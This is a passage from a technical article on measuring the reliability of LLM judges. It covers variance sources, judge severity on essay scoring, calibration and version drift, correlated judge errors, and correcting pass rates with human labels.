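| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Five runs with one prompt and one judge raise the ranking coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78, and an unlimited number of runs would raise it only to 0.80. Four calls split across two prompts and two judges give 0.88.

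Agreement between runs does not reveal a judge's biases for or against particular items. For a single prompt and judge, Krippendorff's alpha across the five runs was typically 0.93, which most researchers would call excellent. Alpha is this high because the biases repeat from run to run, so they raise it just as real differences between items would.

The example also has weaknesses that real studies share. Three judges are too few to estimate how much judges vary in severity, and the 95% interval for that component runs from 0.02 to 4.14. Kishore suggests using six to ten prompt wordings, since they are easy to add. The wordings must keep the same criteria, because a prompt with an extra criterion measures something else.

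No design in the table removes an error that all the judges share. Kishore built such an error into the data by making every judge reward longer requests more than the human raters did. Each additional standard deviation of length raised the judges' scores by 0.23 points relative to the human scores. The coefficients don't reveal this error and even rise slightly, because the model counts the effect of length as a real difference between items. The average over all the judges and prompts correlated at 0.88 with the human average, so ordinary agreement checks did not reveal the error either. It appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between judge and human scores with the length of each request.

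### Twelve judges and the same essays

Real judges can differ in severity much more than Kishore's simulated ones. In Sunkavalli's study, twelve judges from four providers each scored 977 Portuguese essays three times at temperature 0.7. The essays were practice for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which has five criteria and a total score from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained people had rated each essay. The provider withdrew the twelfth, Claude Sonnet 4, during the study. The judges returned only scores, and every reply was readable.

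For the Portuguese essays, the variance came from these sources:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Judge severity | 16.7% |
| Judge × essay | 14.3% |
| Repeated calls | 7.8% |
| Essay topic | 3.5% |
| Judge × topic | 1.0% |

A single call has an average coefficient of 0.89 if only the variation between repeated calls counts as error. Counting differences between judges as error too lowers the coefficient for absolute scores to 0.60, and unlimited calls to one judge would raise it only to 0.65.

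Getting reproducible scores was easy. Nine judges reached a coefficient of 0.80 for agreement with themselves after one call, and the other three after two. At temperature 0, the six cheapest judges reached 0.90 to 1.00 with one call. (As noted earlier, the temperature barely affected the judges' average scores.)

On average, the most lenient judge scored the essays 30 points above the human reference, and the harshest scored them 189 points below it.

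| Judge | Average difference from human scores | Correlation with human scores | Typical error, three calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 |

Correlation doesn't measure a judge's severity, because shifting all of the judge's scores by a constant leaves it unchanged. All twelve judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, but its typical error was larger than Llama 3.3's.

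The human reference scores for these essays came from essay-correction websites that don't identify the raters, so it is uncertain how far the judges are from a good human standard. The 219-point range doesn't depend on these scores, because it compares the judges with each other.

On each of the four sets of English essays, the two trained human raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the eleven judges' averages covered 15–33% of it. Because a range over eleven judges will naturally be wider than a gap between two people, Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'. Even the most accurate judge had a larger error than a second human rater on three of the four sets.

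Severity also depends on the prompt. Rewording the rubric barely changed the judges' order from harshest to most generous on the Portuguese essays, but changed it considerably on the English essays. A judge's severity in one study therefore may not carry over to another prompt or language.

### Calibration and version changes

If people have scored some of the essays, the evaluator can estimate a judge's average offset and subtract it. Sunkavalli tested this on essays held out from the calibration. Without calibration, the average error across judges was 191 points. Subtracting an offset estimated from ten human-scored essays lowered it to 167, from thirty to 162 and from a hundred to 160. Fitting a straight line instead of a constant lowered it to 154, while a more flexible method lowered it only to 178.

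Subtracting a constant leaves most of the error because it can't fix a judge's disagreements about particular essays. Severity may also vary with the quality of the essay. Compared with the human scores, the judges averaged 62 points too high on the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays and 216 points too low on the strongest fifth. Part of this pattern comes from errors in the human scores. Some essays are in the weakest fifth only because a person happened to score them too low, so even an accurate judge's scores would look too high there.

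The English essays have two human ratings, so evaluators can avoid this problem by grouping the essays by the first rating and comparing the judges' scores with the second. The pattern was clear in two of the four sets, absent in one and reversed in the last, so evaluators have to check for it on their own essays.

These errors can decide whether a student passes. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite failed 56% of all the Portuguese essays despite their passing human scores. Calibration on 100 essays cut these false failures to 10%, but another 16% of essays now passed when they should have failed, so about a quarter of the results were still wrong.

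A calibration also stops being valid when the model changes. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points. The other four version changes in the study moved it by +125, −71, +45 and −19 points. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two classes that write equally well would give the second class much lower scores.

Sunkavalli recommends scoring the same small set of essays with the old and new versions. Twenty essays were enough to detect each of the four larger changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point change took about a hundred.

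### Error bars that leave out the judge

Severity is not always the main problem. Messing ran three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) on several tasks, with five prompts, three temperatures and eight runs of each combination. In one task, the judges decided whether chatbot replies were safe. In another, they rated how conservative a reply was from 1 to 5, and in a third, they compared how conservative two replies were.

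| Task | Largest source of variance | Item × judge | Extra variance in the overall average from using one judge instead of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | item × judge | 44% | 106% |
| Conservatism, 1–5 | items | 13% | 23% |
| Conservatism, comparisons | runs and other residual noise | 30% | 101% |

On the safety task, the judges' disagreements were mostly about a small number of borderline replies. Five more runs of each combination would lower the variance of the overall average by less than 0.1%, while doubling the number of items would lower it by 39%. Prompt wording had little effect by itself in any of these tasks. But a language model wrote the alternative wordings, which may be more alike than prompts written by different researchers would be.

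An interval calculated from one prompt, one judge and one temperature leaves out the differences between prompts, judges and temperatures. Messing calculated the usual 95% interval for each of the 45 combinations in a task, then checked how often it contained the average over all the combinations.

| Task | Usual interval | Interval that includes prompt and judge variation |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 93% | 93% |
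| Safe or unsafe | 80% | 93% |
| Conservatism, 1–5 | 49% | 93% |

(The multiple-choice test has an answer key and no judge, so the target there was each answering model's own average.)

Adding items can make this problem worse, because the usual confidence interval narrows around the average for one judge and one prompt, which may be far from the average over all judges and prompts. In Messing's simulation, the interval contained the overall average 45% of the time with 20 items and 5% of the time with 2,000. The real drop could be smaller, because Messing adjusted the sizes of the prompt, temperature and judge effects to make each one easy to see.

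A wider interval doesn't help if the judges' answers are incompatible. In the comparison task, Claude Haiku chose the first reply in 5–15% of cases, depending on the prompt and temperature, GPT-4o in 22–34% and Gemini in 55–71%. Their overall average of 34% describes neither Haiku nor Gemini well. The evaluator should find out why the judges differ before averaging their scores.

### How much extra judges help

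Averaging over judges works best when their errors are unrelated. In one task, Messing found that a single combination of prompt, judge and temperature matched the majority human label 76.3% of the time on average. Averaging over the judges and temperatures raised this to 80.2%, which is better than most single combinations, though the best one reached 84%.

Judges often make the same mistakes, which limits the gain. If k judges have errors of equal size, and the average correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

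k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent judges. This number can never exceed 1/ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation for nine judges from seven model families, using sentence pairs from ChaosNLI. On one of its three parts it was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

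In the first test, the majority vote of the nine judges matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. In the other two, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but identifying the best judge requires human labels. The average judge in the first test matched the human majority about 67.5% of the time, so an evaluator without labels would still have done better there with the panel than with a judge picked at random.

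Kohli's judges chose categories, so the correlation may be different for numeric ratings. If it were the same, and each judge had a typical error of 1.5 points, averaging nine judges would reduce the error to about 1.0, compared with 0.5 if the judges were independent.

### When one fixed judge is enough

Evaluators who only want to compare two systems may argue that a panel is unnecessary. If the same judge scores both chatbots with the same prompt, its severity cancels when they subtract one average from the other. They can then make the limited claim that this judge, with this prompt, scores chatbot A higher than chatbot B.

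This reply is correct for that claim. In Kishore's example, treating the three judges as the only ones of interest raises the ranking coefficient for four prompts and one run from 0.93 to 0.98, because the judges' particular preferences become part of what the evaluator wants to measure. This may be enough for a company that uses one judge to compare each new release with the last, provided the judge stays the same.

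But readers usually take the result as evidence that chatbot A is better than chatbot B. Suppose one judge gives A an average of 7.6 and B 7.2, while a second judge gives them 6.1 and 6.4. The second judge scores lower overall, which doesn't affect the comparison, but it also ranks B above A. With enough questions, both differences can be statistically significant.

Anand measured how often this kind of disagreement matters. Nine judges scored answers from 42 systems (14 models with three configurations each) on a scale from 0 to 5. Here the systems take the place of the items in the earlier formulas. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, the ranking coefficient approaches

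V(system) / [V(system) + V(system×judge)]

For MT-Bench, this limit was 0.60. The nine judges included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, so Anand also calculated the limit for the six current models alone. It rose to 0.798 for MT-Bench and to between 0.83 and 0.93 for the other three question sets. A single judge can therefore be good enough for a general ranking of these systems, depending on the questions and on which judges count as acceptable.

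Small improvements are harder to establish. Across the nine judges, two systems had to differ by at least 0.40 to 1.09 points, depending on the questions, before one judge's result could be distinguished from that judge's own preferences. More questions would not lower these thresholds. Anand found a median improvement of 0.28 points in published papers, which is below this range. The thresholds would be lower for the six current judges, so this comparison probably overstates the problem for careful studies.

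Changing the scoring method can help more than adding questions. On the same MT-Bench material, the number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3 when the benchmark's own template, 1–10 scale and reference answers replaced a generic rubric. When judges instead picked the better of two answers, the limit for one judge rose to 0.99. The judges also tended to favor the first answer, by 8.6 percentage points, so each pair has to appear in both orders.

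A fixed judge is also easier to exploit. In a simulation based on the conservatism ratings, Messing found that a developer who tried ten variants and reported only the best score would gain an average of 0.26 points on a 1-to-5 scale without any real improvement. Averaging over three judges and five prompts cut this gain by 46%.

### Correcting a pass rate with human labels

Human labels can correct a bias that a whole panel shares. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the evaluator needs two properties of the judge. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct answers that it passes, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. If θ is the true share of correct answers, the judge passes a share

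p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

The first term covers correct answers that pass, and the second covers incorrect answers that pass by mistake. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to 1978 work on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula requires a judge that passes correct answers more often than incorrect ones. If the judge passes both equally often, the denominator is zero and its verdicts contain no information about θ.

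Suppose a judge passes 60% of 1,000 answers. People labeled 200 other answers, half as correct and half as incorrect. The judge passed 90% of the correct answers and failed 70% of the incorrect ones. The corrected pass rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.7 + 0.9 − 1), or 50%.

The correction adds uncertainty, because q₀ and q₁ are estimates too. If m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers with human labels, the standard error is approximately

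√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, the corrected estimate has a 95% margin of about 10 percentage points. Without the correction, the result would have been 60% with a margin of 3 points, which excludes the true rate of 50%. Even if the judge scored an unlimited number of new answers, the corrected margin would fall only to 9 points, so the evaluator needs more human labels to narrow it further.

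If people had instead labeled 200 randomly chosen answers from those under test, those labels alone would have given a margin of error of 7 points. With a true pass rate of 50% and equal sensitivity and specificity, the judge has to be right more than about 85% of the time for the corrected result to be more precise than the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where the judging was easier.

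The human-labeled set can have a different share of correct answers from the test set, but the judge's error rates must be the same in both. If the judge passes long incorrect answers more often than short ones, and the test answers are longer, the correction will be wrong. Lee and colleagues suggest correcting short and long answers separately. Taking the majority of repeated calls can also change the error rates, so if each test verdict is a majority of five calls, each verdict on the human-labeled answers must be too.

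### Limits for numeric scores

The same method works for ratings in principle, but it needs many more human labels. The evaluator has to estimate how often the judge gives each score to answers that deserve each score, rather than just two error rates. On a 10-point scale that means 90 separate probabilities, and some scores may be too rare to estimate theirs. An average such as 6.89 also has to be rounded to a whole number first, which discards some of the information from the repeated calls.

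Lee and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 1,000 papers, six possible ratings and a judge that avoided extreme ratings. The judge rated 312 papers "weak accept", when the true number was 250. The correction, based on 200 labeled papers, lowered the estimate to 265. It improved the estimated distribution of ratings but was unnecessary for the mean. With the ratings numbered from 1 to 6, the true mean and the judge's uncorrected mean were both 3.55, because the judge's errors at the two ends canceled. The corrected mean was 3.57.

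For an average score, a simpler correction is often enough:

corrected mean = judge's mean on all items + mean of (human score − judge's score) on labeled items

Suppose the judge's scores for 1,000 answers have a mean of 6.9 and a standard deviation of 2. On 100 other answers of the same kind, the human scores are on average 0.8 points lower than the judge's, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5. The corrected mean is 6.1, with a standard error of 0.16. If human scores also have a standard deviation of 2, the 100 human scores alone would give a standard error of 0.20.

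This correction assumes that the average gap between human and judge scores is the same in the labeled answers as in the answers under test. If the judge scores weak answers too high and strong ones too low, and most of the labeled answers are weak, the correction will make the scores of a strong chatbot even less accurate. Labeling a random sample of the answers under test avoids this problem.

The corrected mean also applies only to the whole set. Subtracting 0.8 from the score of the ice answer would help only if the judge overrated that answer about as much as the others. In Sunkavalli's study, removing each judge's average offset still left a typical error of 160 points out of 1,000 on a single essay.
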